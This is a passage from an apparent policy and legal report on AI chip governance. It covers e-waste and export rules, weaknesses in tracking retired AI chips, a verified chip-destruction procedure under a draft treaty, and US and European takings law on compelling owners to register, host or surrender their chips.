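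The EU's target is to collect e-waste equal to 65% of the average weight of electronics sold in the three previous years. Only three member states met it in 2022, according to European Recycling Platform's *Circular Economy Act and WEEE Directive* (2025). Recycling Magazine reports that nearly half of all e-waste in the EU goes uncollected, and WKO's *The Recyclers Bulletin* (2026) cites an industry estimate that recyclers officially process about 40%. Worldwide, the UN-backed *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* found records of proper collection and recycling for 22% of the 62 million tonnes discarded in 2022.

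These rates would be a poor guide to missing AI chips even if officials calculated them for AI servers alone. Suppose the weight of AI servers sold doubled every year and each server lasted five years. Even if recyclers collected every retired server, the EU's formula would give a collection rate of only 11%, because it divides the weight collected by the much larger weight sold in recent years.

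European Recycling Platform's *Circular Economy Act* (2026) reports that in June the European Commission was considering rules that would cover more types of equipment and create digital registration systems for producers. A formal proposal was due later in the year. A register of producers would still not list individual chips.

About half of US states have e-waste laws. Most make manufacturers pay for collecting televisions, monitors and computers from households, and they seldom apply to data center servers. No federal law requires a company to recycle an old server or to tell anyone what happened to its chips.

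International shipments face stricter rules. Since January 1, 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in waste, has required prior informed consent for all e-waste that crosses a border. The exporting country has to notify the importing country and any country on the route, then wait for written consent. A new entry in the Basel Convention extends this to non-hazardous e-waste, including components and shredded pieces. Not every country takes part:

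- Canada, Israel and New Zealand gave notice that they were unable to accept the changes, according to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2025).
- The United States has never joined the treaty. Recycled Materials Association's *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* expected this to close many foreign markets to American exporters of e-waste, because the treaty limits trade with outsiders.
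- The EU goes further than the treaty and bans e-waste exports to countries outside an OECD agreement on waste shipments, according to the regulation on Eurlexa.

The Basel rules apply only to waste. A working H100 isn't waste, and countries disagree about whether equipment is waste when an exporter says it is going for repair. A smuggler could therefore avoid the consent procedure in many countries by truthfully describing a working chip as used equipment, or by saying a broken one is going for repair. If the exporter declares a container as e-waste, the forms list the type of waste, its weight and its destination, but not the serial numbers of any chips inside.

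### Why weighing is not enough

Microsoft says it reused or recycled 92% of its retired servers and components in the 2025 financial year, in Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). It calculates the rate by weight:

(kilograms reused + kilograms recycled × recycling efficiency) / total kilograms

Recycling efficiency is the share of material that recyclers recover. Suppose Microsoft disposes of 10 tonnes of equipment. Buyers reuse 6 tonnes, and recyclers take the other 4 at 80% efficiency. The combined reuse and recycling rate is (6 + 3.2)/10, or 92%. The rate would be the same whether the 6 tonnes were H100s or power supplies.

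A plug-in H100 card weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so 10 tonnes could contain over 8,000 of them. A 1% error in the weight could hide about 80 missing cards, five times the number that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets an owner keep outside monitored sites. Someone could hide all the cards by replacing them with an equal weight of old power supplies.

Microsoft's figures also depend on reports from the companies that buy or recycle its equipment. Microsoft's software flags unusual entries, and another system gives staff disposal instructions for each item. With these systems in place, Microsoft could probably add serial numbers to the reports fairly easily, but an outsider would still have to trust the companies that write them.

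Contractors don't always do what their customers expect. Between 2014 and 2016, the Basel Action Network, an environmental group, hid location trackers in about 200 old printers and monitors and took them to American recyclers and charity shops. About a third ended up abroad, mostly in Asia. In a later study in ten EU countries, 19 of the 314 devices the group tracked went abroad, 11 of them probably illegally. These studies don't give a loss rate for AI servers. Cloud companies check their contractors more carefully than a household does, but a dishonest contractor would make far more money from an H100 than from an old printer.

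Apple's experience is closer to the problem with chips. It sent more than 500,000 phones, tablets and watches to GEEP, a Canadian recycler, for destruction between 2015 and 2017. When Apple checked the serial numbers, it found that about 18% of the devices were still connecting to phone networks, according to its lawsuit. GEEP blamed dishonest employees. A similar check would miss AI chips in isolated clusters, because they would never connect to a network where their maker could notice them.

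### How to prove that a chip is gone

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Under Article V, paragraph 7, governments may not destroy AI chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission from the treaty's technical body. The draft leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

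Forbidding a government to destroy its own chips guards against false scrap reports, which would be an easy way to build a secret cluster. If 5% of chips fail each year, a country with a million H100s could plausibly report 50,000 working chips as broken. It could then move them to a hidden site, where they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

The rule is awkward for small owners, because someone with 16 working H100s and one dead one would count as having 17, which is over the limit. Officials could solve this by letting owners hand in broken chips at local collection points, which would store them under seal until an inspector came.

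A working procedure could have five steps:

1. **Identify the chip.** An inspector compares the serial number with the registry. If the chip still turns on, the inspector also reads its electronic identifier. A dead chip is harder to identify because the serial number belongs to the circuit board, and a technician could have moved the processor to another board. The inspector therefore has to remove the heat sink and check that the processor is there.
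2. **Take it out of service.** Staff seal the chip in a numbered container, and the registry lists it as awaiting destruction. It still counts toward the owner's total.
3. **Witness the destruction.** The H100's processor is less than 3 centimetres across, so it could pass through a coarse shredder in one piece. The US National Security Agency requires particles of no more than 2 millimetres when it shreds solid-state drives, and the same standard would leave nothing usable of a processor or its memory.
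4. **Reconcile the numbers.** The chips on site should equal the number at the last inspection, plus arrivals, minus departures and certified destructions. If a site had 10,000 chips, received 300, shipped 100 and destroyed 500, inspectors should find 9,700.
5. **Issue a certificate.** It lists the serial numbers, owner, place, date, method and witnesses. The registry closes each entry permanently, so that nobody can use the same serial number to account for another chip.

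An owner could still try to hand in fakes and keep the real chips. Aarne and Petrie recommend that inspectors take detailed images of a random sample of newly made devices to catch tampering, and the same method would work on retired chips. If an owner handed in 300 fakes and inspectors took a random 1% of the submitted chips to a laboratory for examination, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one fake. With 20 fakes, the chance would be only 18%.

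Processing retired chips wouldn't require many people. If the world has ten million AI chips and 5% fail each year, inspectors would have to process 500,000 a year. A pair of inspectors who processed 200 chips a day would need 2,500 days, so about 25 inspectors could do the work in a year. Travel would raise that number, as would a policy of destroying working chips too.

Governments have verified large-scale destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each country had to submit plans for its destruction plants, and international inspectors stayed at the plants while they operated. The inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons by July 2023, more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline. Countries also declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities. Scher and colleagues note that countries verifiably destroyed most of these facilities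 and that inspectors let countries convert the rest to peaceful uses.

Syria's case shows the limits of such inspections. Inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed the chemical weapons it declared, but international investigators later blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. Likewise, a certificate for every declared chip would not show whether a state had undeclared ones. Chips may also be harder to control than nerve agents, because people all over the world would pay for them.

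### Destruction, storage or reuse

The strongest objection to destroying working chips is the loss of useful computing power. Old chips can still run scientific simulations and AI models that answer users' questions. Poorer countries and many universities would be glad to have them. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Oxford researchers had found AI data centers in only 32 countries.

But whoever receives a donated server has to power it. A server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so running it all year costs as much as $5,700 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Some of the universities that most need computing power couldn't power one reliably. Free remote access to chips in a monitored data center might serve them better, and it would also keep the chips in a known place.

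Emissions from making replacements are a weaker objection. Nvidia estimates that making a board with eight H100s releases about 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 164 kilograms per chip. An H100 does the work of about three A100s and uses roughly 5,000 fewer kilowatt-hours a year than the three combined. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that saves 2 tonnes a year, so the H100 offsets the emissions from its manufacture in about a month. With very clean electricity, at 0.03 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it would take more than a year. Including the rest of the server would lengthen both times.

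Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found that electricity accounted for most of the emissions of five Google TPU models from manufacture to disposal. The gain from replacing a chip varies a lot between generations. Google Cloud reports that its Ironwood TPU is 3.7 times better than the TPU v5p in emissions per unit of computing, while the v5p was only 1.2 times better than the v4.

Newer chips haven't reduced total emissions, because developers use them to do more. *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure*, by Verheyden and Eeckhout, studied three TPU generations and found that AI models had grown much faster than the chips' carbon efficiency had improved. ESG Dive reports that Google's indirect emissions from its supply chain and similar sources rose 25% in 2025, mainly because of hardware manufacturing, logistics and data center construction. Arshi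 and Smith (2025) explain in *Harvesting hardware* that Google also reuses old machines to avoid the emissions from making new ones. But reuse cuts those emissions only if the company buys fewer new machines, and while demand for computing power exceeds supply, old servers mostly run alongside new ones.

The waste would also be modest. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of e-waste between 2020 and 2030. Even 5 million tonnes would average less than 1% of the world's e-waste each year. They found that longer use and better recycling could reduce generative AI's e-waste by 16–86%. Destroying a million H100s and their servers would produce about 16,000 tonnes, but inspectors would only need to destroy the accelerators.

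A government that doesn't want to destroy working chips could store them under seal or run them at monitored sites. The table compares these options for a million H100s. The recovery times are estimates based on judgment.

| | Destruction | Sealed storage | Monitored reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power available | None | None until release | All of it, for permitted work |
| Main requirement | Shredders and witnesses, once | About 5,000 m² of warehouse, plus aisles and guards | 1,300 megawatts and constant inspection |
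| Time for a government to misuse the chips if it expels inspectors | Never | Weeks or months | Hours or days |

Storage is cheap and reversible, and inspectors already know how to do it. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Their draft treaty lets officials order chips switched off if they can't verify what the chips are doing. Stored chips would lose most of their commercial value within a few years, but someone could still use them to train a forbidden model, so guards would have to watch them for as long as the treaty lasted.

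Export control seldom justifies destroying working chips. If owners had to report each resale and hand over broken chips, smugglers would lose a cheap source while legitimate buyers could keep using old hardware. Regulators of large training runs have even less reason to destroy working chips, since they mainly need to know when someone gathers enough for such a run in one place.

An international limit is harder. Aarne and Petrie warn that someone could evade an agreement by stockpiling legal chips without built-in controls, and cheap retired chips would be the obvious choice. Governments could start by destroying broken chips, which costs users almost nothing, and storing working ones at monitored sites. Deciding whether to destroy the working chips too would be difficult if a major power seemed likely to leave the agreement, because it could restart its stored chips, while its rivals could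 not quickly replace any they had destroyed.

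## When may a government compel registration or surrender, and must it pay?

The US government could probably make chip owners register their chips and admit inspectors without paying the owners. It would almost certainly have to pay for chips it took and used itself. An order to move chips to an approved site falls between these two cases, but owners would usually bear the cost. No court has ruled on any of these demands for AI chips, so these predictions rest on cases about raisins, eagle feathers, hotels and guns.

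The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts nearly always require the government to pay when it seizes or occupies property, but seldom when it only restricts what the owner does with it.

Suppose a company in Ohio legally bought 100 H100s. At Stoa's price of $25,860 each, they are worth about $2.6 million.

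| Demand | Would the government have to pay? | Closest Supreme Court cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register the chips | Almost certainly not, if officials keep trade secrets confidential | *Monsanto*, *Patel* |
| Admit inspectors | Probably not | *Cedar Point*, *Patel*; *Loretto* for installed monitors |
| Move the chips to an approved site | Probably not, unless the move destroys most of their value | *Penn Central*, *Andrus v. Allard*, *Lucas* |
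| Surrender the chips | Yes if the government keeps them, and probably if it destroys them | *Horne*, *Mugler* |

### Registering the chips

A company that must register its chips spends some staff time and discloses some information, but it keeps the chips. The Supreme Court upheld a similar duty in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), where banks objected to reporting large cash transactions to the Treasury. Congress could even require registration from a company that never trades chips across state lines. In 2005 the Court let Congress ban homegrown marijuana because local growing affects the national market.

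Officials would have less freedom to demand the company's records. Los Angeles made hotels keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could get six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because hoteliers had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they faced a penalty. Neither side disputed the duty to keep a register. A chip regulator could meet this standard by sending the company a subpoena for its invoices, which the company could challenge before facing a penalty. If officials feared that the company would alter its records, they could ask a judge for a surprise warrant.

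The government has more power over "closely regulated" industries, but the Court counted only four: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. A drug company that uses 100 chips to model proteins doesn't obviously belong on that list.

People who hold smuggled chips could have another defense, the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Court overturned a man's conviction for having an unregistered sawed-off shotgun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration details against the person who registered, and the Court upheld the amended law. Corporations do not have this privilege, so the defense matters mainly for individuals. It is another reason to include an amnesty in a census.

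A registry could also expose trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the agency could owe compensation for using or revealing data submitted while a statute promised secrecy. It would not owe compensation for data submitted without such a promise. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, therefore advises regulators not to promise secrecy for information they may later want to publish, though some scholars doubt that this would always avoid a taking.

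The law creating a chip registry could promise to keep entries confidential, because officials need the data but the public mostly doesn't. There would then be no taking as long as officials kept the promise. An international agreement would complicate this if Chinese inspectors could see an American company's entries.

Basic registry entries may not be trade secrets. Musser describes a California law that requires AI developers to publish general information about their training data. xAI sued, but in March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that the law threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed. A confidential list of serial numbers would probably reveal less than the disclosures California requires, but a record of what each chip computes could reveal much more.

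### Admitting inspectors

California once let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a taking, which requires compensation, even though the visits were temporary and the farmers kept their land. Under other parts of the decision, though, the government would probably not have to pay for every visit to a server room.

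But the Court made an exception for inspections that are a condition of a license or permit, as long as they relate to the risk and are roughly proportionate to it. Its examples included inspections of pesticides, drugs and nuclear material. Congress could require a license to run a cluster above a certain size, with inspections as a condition.

It is unclear how far Congress could extend this. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers gave up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest, much as Monsanto gave up data to sell pesticides. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison, writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Courts would have to decide whether an AI chip is more like a pesticide or a raisin. The comparison with pesticides is easier to defend for 10,000 chips that could train a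 dangerous model than for 100.

Inspectors would usually also need the company's consent or a warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), workplace safety inspectors can get a warrant to inspect a company they don't suspect of a violation, if they chose the company under a neutral plan. Random checks of registered chips would fit that rule well.

Monitors sealed into servers are legally riskier for the government. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords allow a cable company to attach its equipment to their buildings. The Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however little space it uses. The state later set the compensation at $1, so the bill for a small monitor might also be low. The government could probably avoid a taking by requiring the chips' owner to buy and own the monitor, since the Court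 suggested that equipment the landlord owned might be different.

### Moving the chips

After a move to an approved data center, the company would still own its chips and could use them remotely. Courts would probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The test weighs three factors:

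- how much money the owner loses
- how far the rule upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested
- whether the government's action looks more like a seizure or like ordinary regulation

The terminal's owner lost, partly because it could still run the station at a profit.

Hosting might cost the Ohio company an extra $3,900 per chip each year, or $390,000 a year in total. That would equal 15% of the chips' value over one year and 45% over three. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals in takings cases against the federal government, found an 18% loss too small to be a taking. It also quoted a lower court that knew of no taking where the loss was below half. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court ordered no payment even though a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in one neighborhood had cut the value of a brickyard's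 land from $800,000 to $60,000, by its owner's account.

The company's expectations are harder to assess. It bought its chips when no law governed where in the United States it could run them, which helps its case. The government's reply would be weak. It would cite Washington's restrictions on AI chips since 2022, but those concern foreign buyers and users, as does the rule of November 2026.

Some owners might be unable to move their chips, such as a hospital that has promised to keep patients' scans in the building. They could cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), about a man who paid $975,000 for two beach lots before the state banned building on them. The Court held that a rule that destroys all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless older property or nuisance law already forbade that use. It added that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules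 might make the goods worthless, at least if their only productive use is sale. Chips have other productive uses, so the hospital might still have a case, but a weak one if it could sell the chips.

A ban on resale alone would be easier to defend. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), dealers had acquired Native American artifacts containing eagle feathers before Congress banned the sale of such feathers. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the dealers could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. An owner who couldn't sell 100 chips but could still use them would lose much less than those dealers did.

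The government might also order owners to switch chips off. During the Second World War, it closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. A long shutdown in peacetime would be harder to justify, especially for chips that lose about 30% of their value each year.

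### Surrendering the chips

In the raisin case, the most relevant one here, the government had told growers to set aside 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next, without payment, to keep raisin prices up. The Court held that the Constitution protects movable property as well as land from physical appropriation, so the growers didn't have to pass the *Penn Central* test. If officials took the Ohio company's chips and ran them in a public data center, a court would almost certainly order payment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, makes the same point against a proposal to take stock from AI companies, citing two leading scholars who disagree about most political and legal issues but agree that outright confiscation requires compensation.

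Destroying chips because they are dangerous is a harder case. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the state's ban on alcohol cut the value of Mugler's brewery from $10,000 to $2,500. The Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state may forbid harmful uses of property under its police power, its general authority to protect health, safety and morals. Mugler kept his building, however, and courts have more recently had to decide whether the same reasoning applies when owners must give up the property itself.

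#### Bump stocks

A bump stock helps a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas, a December 2018 federal rule gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Owners who had complied sued for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case under the police power.

The Federal Circuit reached the same result in 2021 for a different reason. Congress had banned most machine guns in 1986, and the government later read that ban as covering bump stocks. The machine gun law therefore already limited ownership of bump stocks, as Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021) explains. Judge Wallach would have relied on the police power instead, according to Fed Circuit Blog (2021).

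That reasoning lost its basis in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns. Two courts have since let owners' claims proceed. In *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas accepted a claim over three bump stocks after the government withdrew its police power argument. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2026), a manufacturer says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, so its claim would be worth about $30 million to $102 million. The government argued that it had taken nothing because the manufacturer destroyed the devices itself. The court rejected that argument and also let the manufacturer seek the cost of destroying them.

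Neither ruling awards any money. Prost (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, dismissed other owners' appeal of a related order because the lower court hadn't finished with the case. The first owners have been in court for more than seven years, longer than many chips stay in service.

#### Large magazines

Several states ban gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds, including ones that people already own. In California, owners must take them out of the state, sell them to a licensed dealer, hand them to the police or alter them to hold ten rounds. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2021 that this was not a taking because the state acquired nothing and owners could sell or modify their magazines (*Duncan v. Bonta*, Justia). *Duncan v. Bonta* (Graber, 2025) reaffirmed this and cited similar rulings by the First and Third Circuits.

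The Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's magazine ban on Second Amendment grounds in July 2026, so it didn't need to consider the takings claim (Freeman 2026, *Association of New Jersey Rifle and Pistol Clubs, Inc. v. Attorney General*). The ban remains in force while the state asks the Supreme Court to review the decision (Knapp 2026, *New Jersey assault weapons ban remains in effect*).

The Second Amendment does not cover AI chips, so chip owners have little at stake in the two rifle cases that the Supreme Court scheduled for argument on December 2 (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026*, 2026). The pending petition from California gun-magazine owners matters more to them because it also raises the question of whether a state may make people give up lawfully acquired property without compensation (SCOTUSblog, *Duncan v. Bonta*).

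### Would the same reasoning cover chips?

The government avoided paying in these cases either because courts thought an older law had already limited the owners' rights or because the new law left owners an option besides surrender. The first argument is nearly useless against the Ohio company, because no federal law has ever restricted the ordinary possession of AI chips inside the United States.

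The government would have another, more promising argument if the law let the company choose between selling its chips to a licensed data center, fitting them with approved controls and surrendering them. In 2024, the appeals court in Washington, DC, found that the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban was not a taking, because the owner could still sell. But if no licensed buyer wanted A100s and nobody had built a retrofit for them, surrender would be the only option left, and a court could see the law as confiscation.

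The government could also argue that it may destroy useful property to prevent a greater harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down healthy-looking cedars because the trees carried a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards, and it didn't have to pay for the trees. People who believe that unmonitored chips could help cause a catastrophe will find the comparison convincing.

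But each infected cedar could harm an orchard, while 100 H100s doing protein research would become dangerous only if someone used them for a forbidden purpose, perhaps together with many other chips. An international limit on AI would also protect everyone, and the Supreme Court said in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the government shouldn't make a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. Congress seems to have taken this concern seriously with machine guns. Smith notes that it let existing owners keep theirs in 1986, partly to avoid a large compensation bill.

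An emergency could change the result. The Army destroyed oil depots in Manila in 1941 to keep them from Japanese forces, and the Court ruled in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government didn't owe the owners compensation. Officials who disabled a cluster in the middle of a dangerous training run could make a similar argument, but it would be much weaker if they collected chips over two years under a treaty timetable. On balance, a government that gives owners no alternative to surrender should expect to pay.

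### What are the chips worth once the government wants them?

Just compensation usually means fair market value on the day of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. A surrender law would itself lower that price, since nobody would pay $25,860 for a chip that officials are about to collect. Courts therefore ignore price changes that the government's project causes. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) that a government can't drive down a property's value by threatening to take it and then pay the lower price. The rule also protects taxpayers. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the owner of a requisitioned tugboat couldn't collect the part of its price that came from the government's wartime demand for tugs.

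The payment for *N* chips is then roughly

*N* × *P* × (1 − *d*)ᵗ

where *P* is the price just before the announcement, *d* is the ordinary yearly fall in price and *t* is the number of years until the surrender. The table applies this to the Ohio company's chips. The two prices after an announcement are invented for illustration.

| What happens before the surrender | Market price per chip | Likely payment for 100 chips |
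| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $25,860 | $2.59 million |
| News of the surrender law cuts the price | $5,000 | $2.59 million |
| Government purchases raise the price | $32,000 | $2.59 million |
| A year of ordinary aging at 30% | $18,100 | $1.81 million |
| An earlier, separate law adds three years of hosting costs | $14,160 | $1.42 million |

The last row would cause the most litigation. A valid law that lowers prices for reasons unrelated to the taking can lower the compensation too. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Court let the Army pay the legal maximum price for pepper it had requisitioned during the war, although the owner argued that the pepper was worth more. A government could try to exploit this by confining chips first and taking them a year later at a discount of more than $1 million. The company would reply that both steps belonged to one project,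 which would be convincing if officials had announced both from the start.

Market value also leaves out some losses. At September 2026 rents, a neocloud could have expected to earn about $35,000 from an H100 over three years, before staff costs. The market price is $9,140 lower, a gap of $914,000 for 100 chips, and courts don't normally award lost profits on top of market value.

A special tribunal could settle claims much faster than the bump stock litigation has. Musser notes that in *Monsanto* the Court approved a system that required companies to arbitrate claims over pesticide data before suing. He adds that such a system makes courts less likely to strike down a whole law. Chips are easier to value than pesticide data because thousands are identical. An arbitrator could set a price for each model and condition, much as officials would in a voluntary buyback.

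### Europe allows partial payment

Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of both people and companies. The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member, and almost all of them have accepted the protocol. The article distinguishes between depriving owners of their property and controlling how they use it. A government needs a legal basis for either, and must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's.

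A fair balance doesn't always require a government to pay full market value. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British reform that let long-term tenants buy their homes on terms that cost some landlords a lot of money. The court said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate, but that social reforms may justify paying less than the market price. If a government paid 60% of market value for the 100 chips, or about $1.55 million, and had good reasons, it might win in the European Court, but an American court would probably order it to pay the other $1.03 million.

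Rules that only control how owners use their property often require no payment. Confining chips would probably count as control of use. However, a hospital that could neither move nor sell its chips might show that the burden was excessive.

Britain's handgun ban is a useful precedent for surrender. After a school shooting in 1996, Britain banned most handguns and paid owners for the guns they surrendered, but not for lost business. A gun dealer complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected the case in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), partly because expected future income isn't a possession under Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights. A company that rents out AI chips would presumably get the same answer about lost rental income if it had to surrender them.

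Inspectors face limits in Europe too. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for a home can cover business premises, and found a violation where French officials had searched companies and seized documents without a judge's warrant. Separately, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires governments that take property in the public interest to pay fair compensation in good time.

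### What Congress has already authorized

A demand can be constitutional and still be illegal because no statute authorizes it. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman on this ground in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after he seized steel mills during the Korean War.

Registration has the best existing legal basis. The Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure supplies for national defense, lets the president require reports and records from companies. BIS relied on that power in 2024 when it proposed requiring quarterly reports on large clusters, and it could use the same power for a one-time census of data center chips. A new statute would be a much safer basis for a permanent registry that penalized unreported sales, because such a registry would go further than a survey of industry and Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

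**Inspections** have partial support in existing law. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect premises and property when necessary to carry out the act, and export law lets BIS examine export records. Neither creates a licensing system for domestic clusters, so Congress would have to create one to bring routine visits within the *Cedar Point* exception.

The government would need a new law to make companies move their chips. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense, but courts would probably be skeptical if the government tried to stretch that power to cover where companies keep their servers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could make decisions of great economic and political importance.

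The government has no general legal basis for compelling **surrender**. The original Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest, and confiscate some of it during armed hostilities. Under that act, the president could freeze chips owned by a Chinese company's Ohio subsidiary, but not chips owned by a purely American firm.

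A treaty would not remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights. If the United States joined an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would still owe compensation for chips it took from American owners. Congress would also have to pass laws to carry out most of the agreement at home.

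An agency that acts without clear authority could have its program struck down and still have to compensate owners. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered a halt to many evictions. The Supreme Court blocked the order as beyond the agency's powers. Landlords sued for compensation, and the Federal Circuit ruled in 2024 that the order could still be a taking, because officials had issued it within the normal scope of their duties. The government let its deadline for challenging that decision pass, according to NAA's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, a landlords' association page, so the case will go back to a lower court to settle damages. When the Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), some of its judges wrote that only the Supreme Court could settle which unlawful acts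 the government has to pay for. Until it does, if officials order owners to destroy chips under a doubtful reading of an old statute, the government risks having to pay for the chips years later.
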